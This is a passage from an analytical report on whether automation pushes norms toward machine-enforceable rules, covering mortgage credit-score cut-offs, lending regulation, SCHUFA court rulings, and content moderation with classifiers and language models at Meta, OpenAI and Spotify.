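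For 2005 and 2006, when house prices do matter, they tried two corrections. They first refitted the model every year on all the earlier loans. They then also added the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table gives the average gap between actual and predicted default rates, in percentage points.

| Model | Loans from 2005 | Loans from 2006 |
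|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Less than a quarter of the original error for 2006 remains after both corrections. Lost soft information may have caused more of the error than that, because the refitted models were based on loans made after lenders had begun to sell more of them, so they already reflected part of the change. But house prices clearly explain a lot of the later defaults.

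Other tests support the role of soft information. When the economists used earlier low-documentation loans to predict defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for low-documentation loans than for loans with full proof of income and assets, although both kinds were common in the same neighbourhoods. The range of interest rates at a given score also narrowed, whereas it should have widened if cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers.

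The study's main weakness is that it doesn't show how much each lender sold. It compares years, and much else changed in the mortgage market between 1997 and 2006. Economists also can't, by definition, observe soft information, so they have to infer its disappearance from prices and defaults.

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a more specific objection. They studied loans from 2004 to 2016, including the years after 2008 when private companies had almost stopped securitising mortgages. Default models still performed badly on loans from periods outside their training data, whether they used logistic regression or random forests, which combine many decision trees. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in the economy that alter how a borrower's characteristics relate to later trouble, such as losing a job.

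If models also fail when securitisation is rare, a failed model is weak evidence that lenders stopped gathering soft information. The narrower range of interest rates and the difference between kinds of documentation are better evidence, because a general economic shock doesn't easily explain either. Both mechanisms were probably at work before the crisis, but the studies don't give a reliable estimate of how much each contributed.

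The 2015 version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig) describes the missing information as "unreported" characteristics. The change of wording is useful because some of what lenders ignored may have been easy to write down. A mortgage file can include a second job or an explanation for a missed payment without anyone passing it on to investors. Such a fact drops out of the decision because someone chose which fields to send, much as Universal Credit left out facts that its designers had not provided for.

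### Either side of 620

Two people with credit scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. If lenders treat them very differently, comparing their loans may show the effect of that treatment. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) made this comparison in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, using more than a million securitised home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. They argued that investors followed an old rule of thumb against loans to borrowers scoring below 620, so lenders could more easily sell loans to those above it.

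Keys and colleagues found more than twice as many low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The borrowers above the line should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 5% within two years. The researchers concluded that lenders checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

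They found a similar jump in the number of loans at a score of 600 among borrowers with full documentation, but no significant difference in defaults. This fits their explanation, since an interview adds less when the lender already has proof of income and assets.

Bubb and Kaufman agree that lenders checked less carefully above 620, but give a different reason. In the 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders to give applicants above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae set similar lines. Neither company refused loans below 620, and Fannie Mae told underwriters to consider whether other strengths made up for a low score.

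Software then spread these cut-offs through the market. From the mid-1990s, most lenders adopted Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, which use facts such as credit score and debt to produce a recommendation. If the program recommends approval, the lender usually investigates no further. If it refers the case, an underwriter may look at unusual income, cash reserves and the reasons for recent payment problems, and may interview the applicant. The programs calculated risk as a smooth function of the score, but their designers added overriding rules at cut-offs such as 620. An applicant with a score of 619 was therefore more likely to get a human review than one with 620.

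Their data included both mortgages that lenders had kept and those they had sold, which allowed a direct test. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%. The share of loans that lenders sold barely changed at 620, and if anything fell by 0.6 points. Ease of sale can't explain the jump in defaults if lenders were no more likely to sell loans above 620 than below it.

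Bubb and Kaufman also applied the earlier method to loans that lenders had kept. The number of these loans rose at 620 too, and their default rate jumped by 6.5 points. A simpler explanation is that lenders changed their checks at 620 for all loans, whereas the original reasoning would imply that *keeping* loans makes lenders careless. The cut-off also remained in 2008 and 2009, when the private securitisation market had almost closed.

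Three of the original team, Keys, Seru and Vig, replied that the evidence looks different for low-documentation subprime loans taken separately. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012) used their data on sold and retained loans and reported that securitisation affected lenders' checks through the share of loans they sold and the time a sale took. Bubb and Kaufman object to separating out low-documentation loans, because lenders decide how much documentation to ask for. The share of these loans jumps at a credit score of 620, so selecting them means selecting cases in which lenders had already relaxed their checks.

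For the market as a whole, Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the cut-off at 620. Securitisation may still have weakened lenders' checks in general. A jump at one score can't prove that it did, but the changes in interest rates that Rajan and colleagues found suggest so.

Bubb and Kaufman's account also fits drift toward enforceability more closely than the original one. Freddie Mac had asked lenders to establish whether each borrower was willing to repay, and cut-offs coded into software then helped decide which borrowers a person would look at. But the cut-offs did not originate in software, and Bubb and Kaufman show why a lender could want one even without a computer. An interview costs about the same for every applicant, but its value falls as the score rises, so at some score it stops being worthwhile. Lenders with different costs would probably have chosen different cut-offs,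 but the software gave them the same one, even for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would never buy.

### How a team defined a good lead

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes how people in one company settled on a definition, a process that large loan databases can't show. It is based on six months of fieldwork with the company's data science team. Part of the business collected the details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these details to dealers as "leads". The company wanted to send dealers better leads.

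A better lead could have meant someone a particular dealer would agree to finance, or someone likely to complete the purchase. But to train a model, the team needed an outcome that its data recorded for enough people. Over a series of discussions, the business staff and data scientists negotiated a definition as they found out what data they could get and what seemed feasible to predict. They settled on whether a person's credit score was above a threshold.

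The new definition changes who counts as a good lead. Someone with a low score, a steady wage and a large deposit is a bad lead under the threshold, even though that person may be an excellent customer for a dealer who specialises in such buyers. Someone who has just lost a job could still be a good lead if their score is high enough.

This is unusually direct evidence of cause, because a researcher was present while people made the decisions, whereas mortgage data show only the results of such decisions. The team needed a target for a model, and it shifted its definition of "good" toward something it could measure. The evidence still comes from one project in one company, and managers could change this commercial definition at any time. Passi and Barocas also emphasise that, with different data or more time, the team might have chosen one of the other versions of the problem it considered.

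### A price in place of a ratio

In one important case, US mortgage rules replaced a fixed ratio with a figure that can reflect almost anything a lender knows. This suggests that automation does not always push lenders and regulators toward fewer and cruder facts.

Since 2014, American mortgage lenders have had to make a reasonable effort to check that borrowers can repay. If a loan is a "qualified mortgage", the lender gets legal protection against claims that it failed to do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator that wrote the rule, originally limited the main category to borrowers whose monthly debt payments took up no more than 43% of their income before tax. Under that limit, a borrower earning $6,000 a month could have debt payments of at most $2,580.

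The ratio was easy to calculate, but it was hard to define which income and debts counted. An appendix to the rule set this out, but lenders complained that it was unclear and didn't suit people with irregular earnings, such as the self-employed. A temporary exception covered loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, whatever their ratio. The CFPB estimated that about 957,000 loans made in 2018 relied on the exception because their ratios were above 43%, so letting it expire could have made credit harder to get.

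In December 2020 the CFPB replaced the debt-to-income limit with a test of the loan's price, and compliance became mandatory in October 2022. The test compares the loan's annual percentage rate with a published average for similar loans to low-risk borrowers. For most larger first mortgages, a rate less than 1.5 percentage points above the average gives the lender the strongest legal protection. If the average is 6.5%, for example, a loan at 7.5% qualifies. A rate at least 1.5 but less than 2.25 points above the average gives weaker protection, which a borrower can try to overcome in court. Lenders must still consider the borrower's debts and income, but no single ratio determines whether the loan qualifies for protection.

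The rule became easier to enforce in one sense, because a computer can compare two interest rates even more easily than it can add up someone's debts. But a computer could also apply the 43% limit, and the CFPB changed the rule mainly because it was concerned about access to credit and considered the ratio too narrow a measure. The new test also leaves lenders more discretion. A lender that learns something reassuring about a self-employed builder can offer a lower rate, and the loan may then qualify.

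If lenders underestimate a danger, a test based on the interest rates they charge will underestimate it too. In the boom years, lenders came to base rates mainly on credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, so such a test would have reflected little else. Bubb and Kaufman found that at the credit-score cut-off of 620, interest rates rose by only about 0.06 percentage points, while the default rate rose by more than 3 percentage points.

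### Fannie Mae drops its minimum score

The 620 cut-off became stricter after the boom years covered by the studies. Bubb and Kaufman note that Fannie Mae had no minimum score until 2008, when it introduced one with some exceptions. A score below 620 had been a reason to look more carefully at an applicant, and it now became a reason to reject the loan. The timing suggests that the minimum was introduced more because of heavy losses in the financial crisis than because the software required one, since the software had worked without a minimum for over a decade.

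Fannie Mae removed the minimum credit score of 620 from Desktop Underwriter for new applications from 16 November 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) describe the replacement as a minimum standard of credit risk, based on the program's own evaluation of the credit report. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

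An applicant with a score of 610 and large savings may now get a loan that the old minimum would have ruled out. But the change may not be large. Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* quotes Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing regulator, as calling it a "small or nothing deal for underwriting". Scores still affect the cost of a loan because Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) includes price adjustments based on them. Lenders can also keep their own minimums. Pennymac accepted the change for most products but kept a minimum of 620 for one type of refinancing.

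The old minimum score still applies when a person assesses the application. *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, a summary by the website Homebuyer.com, gives minimums of 620 for fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate loans when an underwriter reviews the application by hand. This reverses the usual association of machines with rigid rules and people with flexible standards. Software can weigh a dozen facts about every applicant at almost no extra cost, but Fannie Mae can't directly supervise thousands of underwriters, so it uses a simple limit to control their judgment.

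So a rule can become easier for a machine to apply without becoming simpler. Anyone could understand "at least 620", even if they thought it unfair, but an applicant can't work out in advance whether they meet a risk standard inside a proprietary program. The new rule also depends more on the machine, because no underwriter could apply it without the software.

The growing number of scores may be another reason to avoid a fixed minimum. Liezel Once (2026) reported in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* that the regulator had made a rival to FICO available to every lender that sells to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Once (2026) also reported, in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, that a newer FICO version is due to be fully in use by that date. If the same borrower can have 615 on one score and 635 on another, whether they meet a minimum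 of 620 depends on which score the lender uses.

### When soft information becomes hard

Lenders can also respond to a poor proxy by collecting more data. With a customer's permission, a lender can now download months of bank transactions and see when wages arrive, how much is left before payday and whether the person pays rent on time. An ordinary credit file shows little of this. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, studied data from six lenders in 2019 and found that such cash-flow information predicted repayment about as well as traditional scores, and that the two combined often predicted it better than either alone.

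This extends lending decisions to people the older scores didn't cover. A tenant who has paid rent for ten years but never had a credit card may have no score. In 2021, Fannie Mae began letting its software count rent payments in a borrower's favour. As with the French payslip, Fannie Mae improved its records instead of accepting a definition that fitted the old ones.

Some information stays soft, however. Bank data can show that a salary stopped in March and resumed in June, but not that the borrower was caring for a dying parent and is unlikely to do so again. They also do not show that an employer is about to close, which a local loan officer might have heard.

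Cash-flow data thus weaken the claim that automation must narrow the evidence lenders use to judge creditworthiness. As recording becomes cheaper, lenders can consider more facts. But those facts still have to leave a digital trace, and people who are paid in cash or don't want to share their bank records may find it harder to prove they are reliable.

### SCHUFA and the duty to explain

In Germany, banks, landlords and phone companies commonly consult SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, before they accept a customer. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

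The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted, the person could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked.

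The ruling recognises drift in practice. The bank still formally assessed the applicant, but in most cases the score had already determined the result. The court relied on the German court's description and did not measure how often banks overrule a score, so the ruling is better evidence of how the law treats reliance on scores than of how common that reliance is.

In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a simpler score. It ranges from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 published criteria, including past payment problems, the age of a person's oldest bank contract and how long they have lived at their current address. People can now check the result by looking up their points for each criterion and adding them up, which may also make it easier to spot a wrong entry.

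A duty to explain may therefore favour simple criteria, because 12 numbers are easier to explain than a formula with hundreds of inputs. The timing is consistent with this, but campaigners had demanded more openness from SCHUFA for years before the ruling, and the court did not require a simpler formula. Simpler criteria can also miss useful distinctions. For example, someone who moves to another city for a better job has a newer address, and SCHUFA has no income data that could show why they moved.

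Lenders can also explain a complicated model without replacing it. In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a company had refused someone a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. It held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of how their data had been used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A bureau can do this for a model with hundreds of inputs, for example by telling the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have led to acceptance.

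Experience in the United States supports this reply. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. Scoring companies responded by supplying a short list of the main reasons with each score, such as high card balances or a recent missed payment, so their models could keep becoming more complex.

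The duty may do more to discourage soft information. An applicant can check a reason such as "You missed two payments last year", and a court can review it. "The loan officer doubted your account of the business" is much harder to defend, even if the officer was right, so a cautious lender may prefer not to record or use that kind of judgment. This protects people from prejudice disguised as intuition. But a lender who wants to refuse a loan on a good hunch needs something measurable to support it, and one who wants to approve a loan on a hunch has little to show an auditor if the loan goes bad.

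The European Union's newer consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess applicants' income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If a lender uses automated processing, the applicant can ask for a person to review the case and explain the assessment. Whether the reviewer can learn anything the software left out will depend on how much time the lender gives them and whether they are free to change the result.

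## Content moderation: policies rewritten for classifiers and language models

Social media companies replaced judgment with detailed rules before software could assess posts. Facebook and YouTube wrote those rules for human reviewers, who eventually numbered in the thousands. The rules were therefore not an effect of automation, even if machines apply them today. Most of the automated systems that came later were classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to recognise prohibited content. Companies have recently given part of the work to large language models, which can process the text of the policy itself.

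### Rules for reviewers on three continents

In mid-2006, YouTube had 60 people reviewing all the videos users reported. Ten handled violence, nudity and similar material, working from one page of bullet points. Facebook's instructions were about as short when Dave Willner joined its moderation team in 2009. He remembered a list of "things like Hitler and naked people", with no explanation of why they were on it. Earlier, reviewers had learned to remove whatever made them feel bad. These were standards, and they were workable while most reviewers were young Americans judging posts by people much like themselves.

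Facebook then opened an office in Dublin, hired contractors and set up another team in Hyderabad. Willner saw that forty reviewers told to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist. The first draft of the new rules was about 15,000 words long and relied on things a reviewer could see. Willner explained that a company can tell people to delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes. By 2018 the rules filled more than 80 pages.

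Under the rule on credible threats, for example, reviewers removed a post if it specified any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. They had to remove "I'll get Tom outside the gym at six", even if Tom's best friend wrote it as a joke, but could leave up "I am going to kill Tom" because it names only a target.

Bullying was harder because it depends on the history between two people and on which of them has more power. A reviewer looking at a reported post could see neither. Facebook decided to remove a post if a private individual complained that it was about them and they disliked it. Jud Hoffman, the company's global policy manager, was sure that some people took advantage of this. Like the designers of the British benefit cap, Facebook chose a test that fitted the information it had, although people rather than a program had to apply it.

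Facebook wrote its public Community Standards after its internal rules and drew on them, so the standards were partly a summary of what reviewers could apply consistently. Machines played no part in making the policies easier to enforce. Growth explains the change well enough, since the site had more posts, more kinds of users and reviewers with less in common. This counts against any claim that AI started the shift from standards to rules. But the shift also made automation easier, because reviewers who follow observable criteria produce consistent labels, which training a classifier requires.

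### Thresholds, and an exception that disappeared

Some automated moderation requires no interpretation. PhotoDNA, for example, converts known images of child abuse into numerical signatures and checks whether a new upload matches one. A classifier has to deal with content that nobody has seen before, so it estimates a probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how a team at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does this with a language model. The model reads an instruction, the policy and the content, and the system treats the content as a violation if

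Pr(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ

Engineers choose the threshold τ by testing the model on posts with known answers. They try to balance precision, the share of flagged posts that break the policy, and recall, the share of violations that the system flags.

Suppose a system scores 1,000 posts above 0.9, and 950 of them break the policy. It scores another 1,000 between 0.6 and 0.9, and 700 of those break it. With a threshold of 0.9, the system removes 50 posts that follow the policy. If the engineers lower the threshold to 0.6, the system catches 700 more violations but also removes another 300 allowed posts. The engineers have then changed which posts can stay up without changing the written policy.

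Teams often measure recall (the share of violations a model finds) at a fixed level of precision (the share of flagged posts that are real violations). In one of Meta's tasks, the model found only 5% of violations at 90% precision. When the researchers had it give a first answer, consider specific pieces of evidence and answer again, it found 59%. Enforcement can therefore catch more than ten times as many violations without any change to what the policy prohibits.

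A target for overall precision can also hide the loss of a rare exception. For example, a nudity policy might prohibit 9,800 of 10,000 photographs that show women's nipples and allow the other 200 under an exception for health. A classifier that removes all 10,000 has a precision of 98% and a recall of 100%. A team with a precision target of 95% would count this as a success, even though the classifier removed every photograph that the exception allows.

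In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms on Instagram. Five showed uncovered nipples, which the company's written policy allowed for breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post after failing to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the picture. The user took the case to the Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review disputed decisions. The company then restored the post in December, after the awareness campaign had ended. The Board's ruling, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, describes policies enforced by fully automated removal as "essentially embedded into code".

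The written policy was not changed to suit the classifier. The Board asked for more explicit wording, because Instagram's short guidelines just told users not to post nudity. It also asked for better detection of text in images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the company made this improvement in July 2021, and that over 30 days in early 2023 the improvement sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed.

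Meta still removed some posts that the exception allowed. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more posts from October and November 2024, including drawings that explained how to check for symptoms. Meta restored all of them after the Board asked. Fifteen disputed posts can't show how common the error is, and human reviewers may have made some of the mistakes. But Meta had declined to guarantee a human review of every appeal against a nudity removal, because it sometimes lacked enough reviewers. Users whose posts follow the written policy may therefore be unable to get a person to review the removal, which is an example of the drift this report describes.

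### January 2025: fewer filters and looser rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced changes to the company's policies and how it enforced them. Meta's filters had looked for violations of every kind. In remarks quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, Zuckerberg said they would now focus on illegal and high-severity content, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. At the same time, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its written policies on subjects such as hate speech.

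If Meta rewrote its rules because of the classifiers' limits, we would expect it to have simplified the rules that the software applied worst. Some evidence supports this explanation. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Zuckerberg justified ending proactive moderation largely by citing the number of mistakes, and looser rules leave fewer borderline posts to get wrong.

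But Meta's new wording gave classifiers one more distinction to learn. It allowed users, for example, to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, while similar insults against other groups remained banned. The digital rights group EFF objected that Meta had justified the changes by pointing to what people can say on television or in Congress, but had applied that standard selectively, mainly to allow more anti-LGBTQ speech. Political pressure or the preferences of Meta's leaders can explain that selectivity, but ease of enforcement can't.

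The new policy text doesn't fully explain the change in enforcement either. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, and looser rules and higher thresholds both contributed to that drop. But spam removals also fell, from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, even though the relaxed policies concerned speech rather than spam. Spam comes in waves, so a single quarter is weak evidence. Still, the most likely explanation is that Meta's leaders decided to leave more content up and changed both the rules and the filters to do it.

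Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while most kinds of harmful content had become no more common. A company can halve its mistakes by removing fewer posts, even if its judgment doesn't improve. If it used to remove 100 posts and get 10 wrong, and now removes 40 and gets five wrong, it makes half as many mistakes but its error rate has risen from 10% to 12.5%. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, would show this difference, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) included data on it for the first time.

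Enforcement did change one text in this episode. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta acknowledged that violent and graphic content had become more common on Facebook because of the effort to reduce mistakes. Meta responded in part by improving its enforcement guidance, the internal instructions for applying the public rules. It did this to catch more of this content, so there is no sign that the guidance became easier for a machine to apply.

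### New enforcement under the same rules

A later change at Meta is a better test, because the company changed its enforcement but not its public rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) described a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" with more advanced models, and stated that the Community Standards "aren't changing as a part of this shift". Meta expected the new systems to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages, and to understand slang and coded expressions better. If Meta is right, it has less reason to simplify its policies than it had with the older classifiers.

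By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, says human review might fall by 90%, but only for certain types of content. It also puts the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, so cost is a strong motive for the automation, whatever its effect on the rules.

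In Meta's own tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much worse account that employees gave to the Guardian. They said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that only "skeleton teams" of staff remain. Both accounts could be accurate. A system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse on the rare posts for which a policy has exceptions, and the employees who deal with complaints would mostly see those posts.

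Appeals matter more as first decisions become automatic. Meta promised in March that people would make the final decision when a user appealed against losing an account. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who had lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to AI. If so, the written right to appeal is the same, but users often don't get the human decision Meta promised.

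Other platforms have also moved people away from making first decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, including TikTok and X. People mostly handle difficult cases and appeals, or label data to train the software. X, like Meta, has reduced enforcement in the name of free speech, which is another sign that politics can change moderation policy independently of technology.

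### The policy becomes the instruction

To train an older kind of classifier, people label thousands of posts according to the written policy, and the software learns only from their labels. With policy-as-prompt, a company gives a language model the policy itself as instructions for classifying posts. Editing the policy then changes the model's decisions immediately, so policy writers have a new reason to care how a machine interprets their wording.

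OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes the basic method. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples. The model then uses the guideline to label the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons and clarify any ambiguous parts of the guideline. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI claimed that the method shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. The acknowledgments include Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's rules in 2009.

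Suppose a policy bans posts that glorify violence, and the model flags a fan's praise for a boxer's knockout. The experts had labelled the post as allowed, so they add to the policy that praising lawful sport doesn't count as glorifying violence. A new human reviewer might have made the same mistake, so the clearer policy helps reviewers as well as the model.

Suppose the model flags a bitter joke by someone who survived an attack. All the experts recognise the irony, so the policy was clear enough for people. The experts can add an explanation to the policy, send such posts to a human reviewer or accept some errors. They would be drifting toward enforceability only if they gave up the distinction and banned all jokes about attacks.

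The method discourages a ban on all jokes. The experts' labels record what they want the policy to achieve, and the ban would contradict their label on the survivor's post. They would have to change that label too, which is hard to do without noticing. This protection is weaker for rare cases. If a set of 200 examples contains no joke by a survivor, a revision can remove the distinction between survivors' jokes and other jokes without contradicting any label.

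A company can also leave the policy alone and train the model to follow it better. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples to define the correct standard. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, a few hundred examples often worked as well as tens of thousands did with ordinary training. This makes it much easier to fit the model to the policy, but training still takes expert labels and computing time, whereas anybody with access to the prompt can rewrite a sentence of the policy in a minute. Software can also propose the new wording, as it did in a Princeton experiment on rewriting rules for language models.

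### Advice on wording

The advice has since become more specific. In October 2025, OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools, published the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. The model is free and classifies text according to whatever policy the user supplies. The guide recommends a fixed structure for the policy, with instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and four to six short borderline examples. It also recommends specifying which policy takes priority if two conflict.

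The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually" because they could confuse the model or lead it to flag innocent posts. But these words also give a reviewer a little discretion. If nudity is "generally" not allowed, a reviewer can keep a picture that the policy's writers didn't foresee, such as the 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which Facebook removed in 2016 and then restored. The reviewer would have no ground for keeping it if the policy instead banned nudity except in three listed situations and news photography wasn't one of them.

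The guide does advise writers to add a route to manual review for ambiguous situations, especially those involving regional and language differences. This resembles the residual group in the Danish guidance, and it moves discretion from the policy's wording to a human reviewer. The guide's sample spam policy handles doubt another way, by lowering the severity one level and asking for clarification, so unclear cases get milder treatment.

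Length is also a constraint. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, worked best. Willner's first draft for Facebook would come to about 20,000 tokens, so a company with rules of that size would have to split them up and shorten the parts. The guide recommends compressing each category of a long policy to 300 to 600 tokens, including examples. A good editor might do this without losing anything important, but the rarest exceptions are the obvious things to cut.

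This is published advice to change policy texts so that a machine can apply them, which is more direct evidence of drift than most fields offer. It doesn't show how many companies followed the advice, or whether their policies lost substance when they did. Much of the advice would also improve instructions for people, an overlap acknowledged in the guide's comparison of policy length for models and for human readers. It also applies to only one model, which OpenAI suggests using selectively, after cheaper classifiers have filtered the content. OpenAI expects a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples to do better on a given task.

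### Structure and detail in a test at Spotify

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) at Spotify tested how much the wording of a policy matters. They used 2,115 requests in which users described a playlist they wanted. Moderators had labelled each request as acceptable or as violating a specific policy, such as the one on hate, self-harm or sexual content. The researchers gave the policies to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, and asked it to sort the requests into the same categories.

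The researchers first rewrote the policies in several styles while keeping the meaning almost the same. A structured version with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and a verbose version gave the lowest. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, gave nearly equal accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%), but for some requests the model's answer depended on which of the two it was given.

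Editing a prompt without changing the policy's meaning can still change the outcome for a particular user, even if the overall accuracy that a manager sees stays the same. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, but they would rarely reverse a decision because a comma in the policy changed. Palla and colleagues propose recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it, so that such effects can be traced.

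In a second test they added information to the policies in stages, including further facts and examples. Accuracy improved on average as the policies became more detailed, although the effect varied between categories. This is compatible with the poor result for verbose policies, which used more words without adding content. It also complicates the idea that language models work best with simple rules. In this test the model did best with clear organisation and benefited from detail, and a clearly organised, detailed policy can still contain many exceptions.

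Palla and colleagues also worry that experts will start to favour whatever a language model processes efficiently, even where it serves the policy's purpose badly, and that platforms' rules will become simpler and more uniform. This prediction goes well beyond these results. They compare the process to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which they say pushed local stations toward the same mainstream norms.

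The experiment doesn't test that prediction. It measured the model's accuracy while keeping the meaning of the policies nearly constant, whereas the prediction is about people changing the meaning. Reformatting a policy as bullet points doesn't change its substance. Supporting the prediction would require evidence that writers remove the nuance from a rule after seeing a model fail on it. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o-mini, so a difficulty that might have led a writer to simplify a rule in 2025 may no longer exist.

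### Community rules and the study they need

A similar worry arises in online communities where volunteers write the guidelines, argue about difficult posts and revise the rules as their norms change. Neumann and colleagues warn that if a language model takes over enforcement, volunteers may reword the rules so that the model doesn't misread them. The guidelines then "become what the generative AI system can operationalize", and change as the models change.

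Volunteers who apply an online community's rules learn where those rules work badly and bring that knowledge to the next discussion. If a language model applies the rules instead, fewer members could gain that experience, and later revisions could depend more on what the model gets wrong. The real instructions may also move into a prompt that ordinary members can't read, because some moderators fear that publishing it would help people reword posts to get past filters. The company that built the model can also give it instructions that override the community's.

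Neumann and colleagues argue this without presenting data on communities whose rules have changed in this way. Parts of the argument are plausible on general grounds, particularly the loss of experience. But a community could also use the time it saves on spam to discuss difficult cases more carefully. The outcome probably depends on whether members keep reviewing some decisions themselves.

A before-and-after study of policy texts could settle much of this. Researchers would collect the rules of platforms or communities from before and after they adopted language models, and the rules of similar platforms or communities that did not adopt them. They would count features such as vague terms, exceptions and numerical limits, ideally without knowing which version came first. If, to use invented figures, vague terms fell from 12 to 7 per thousand words among the adopters and from 12 to 9 among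 the others, the best estimate of the effect of adoption would be a drop of two per thousand words (five minus three).

Researchers need the comparison group because politics and new laws also change policies, as happened at Meta in 2025. Meta's phased move to AI-first enforcement may provide one within a single company, if some policy areas switch much earlier than others. Facebook's public standards originally followed its internal rules, so a change might appear in enforcement guidance or prompts before it reaches the public text. Researchers would need the company's cooperation to see the guidance and prompts.

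They could then test why a company made a particular edit by giving the old and new versions of the policy to both human reviewers and the model. If both made fewer mistakes with the new version, the edit was probably just better drafting. If only the model improved, and the reviewers now had to remove posts that the old version had let them keep, the company had changed its policy to suit the model.

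## Whether language models can apply vague standards

In the earlier cases, much of the pressure to rewrite norms comes from software that needs a number or a yes-or-no answer. A language model can accept a word like "reasonable" without a stricter definition, along with a description of the circumstances. If models apply such words about as well as officials do, an organisation can automate its decisions and keep its standards, and could even restore standards it gave up to suit older software. This is probably the most serious objection to the claim that automation makes norms drift toward rules that machines can enforce easily.

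The cost argument for drift looks much weaker if the objection is right. In the earlier example of an agency with a million cases a year, a rule that software could apply for 1 euro a case saved 49 million euros a year. If a language model can apply the standard for 2 euros a case, the saving falls to 1 million, which may not cover the cost of drafting the rule.

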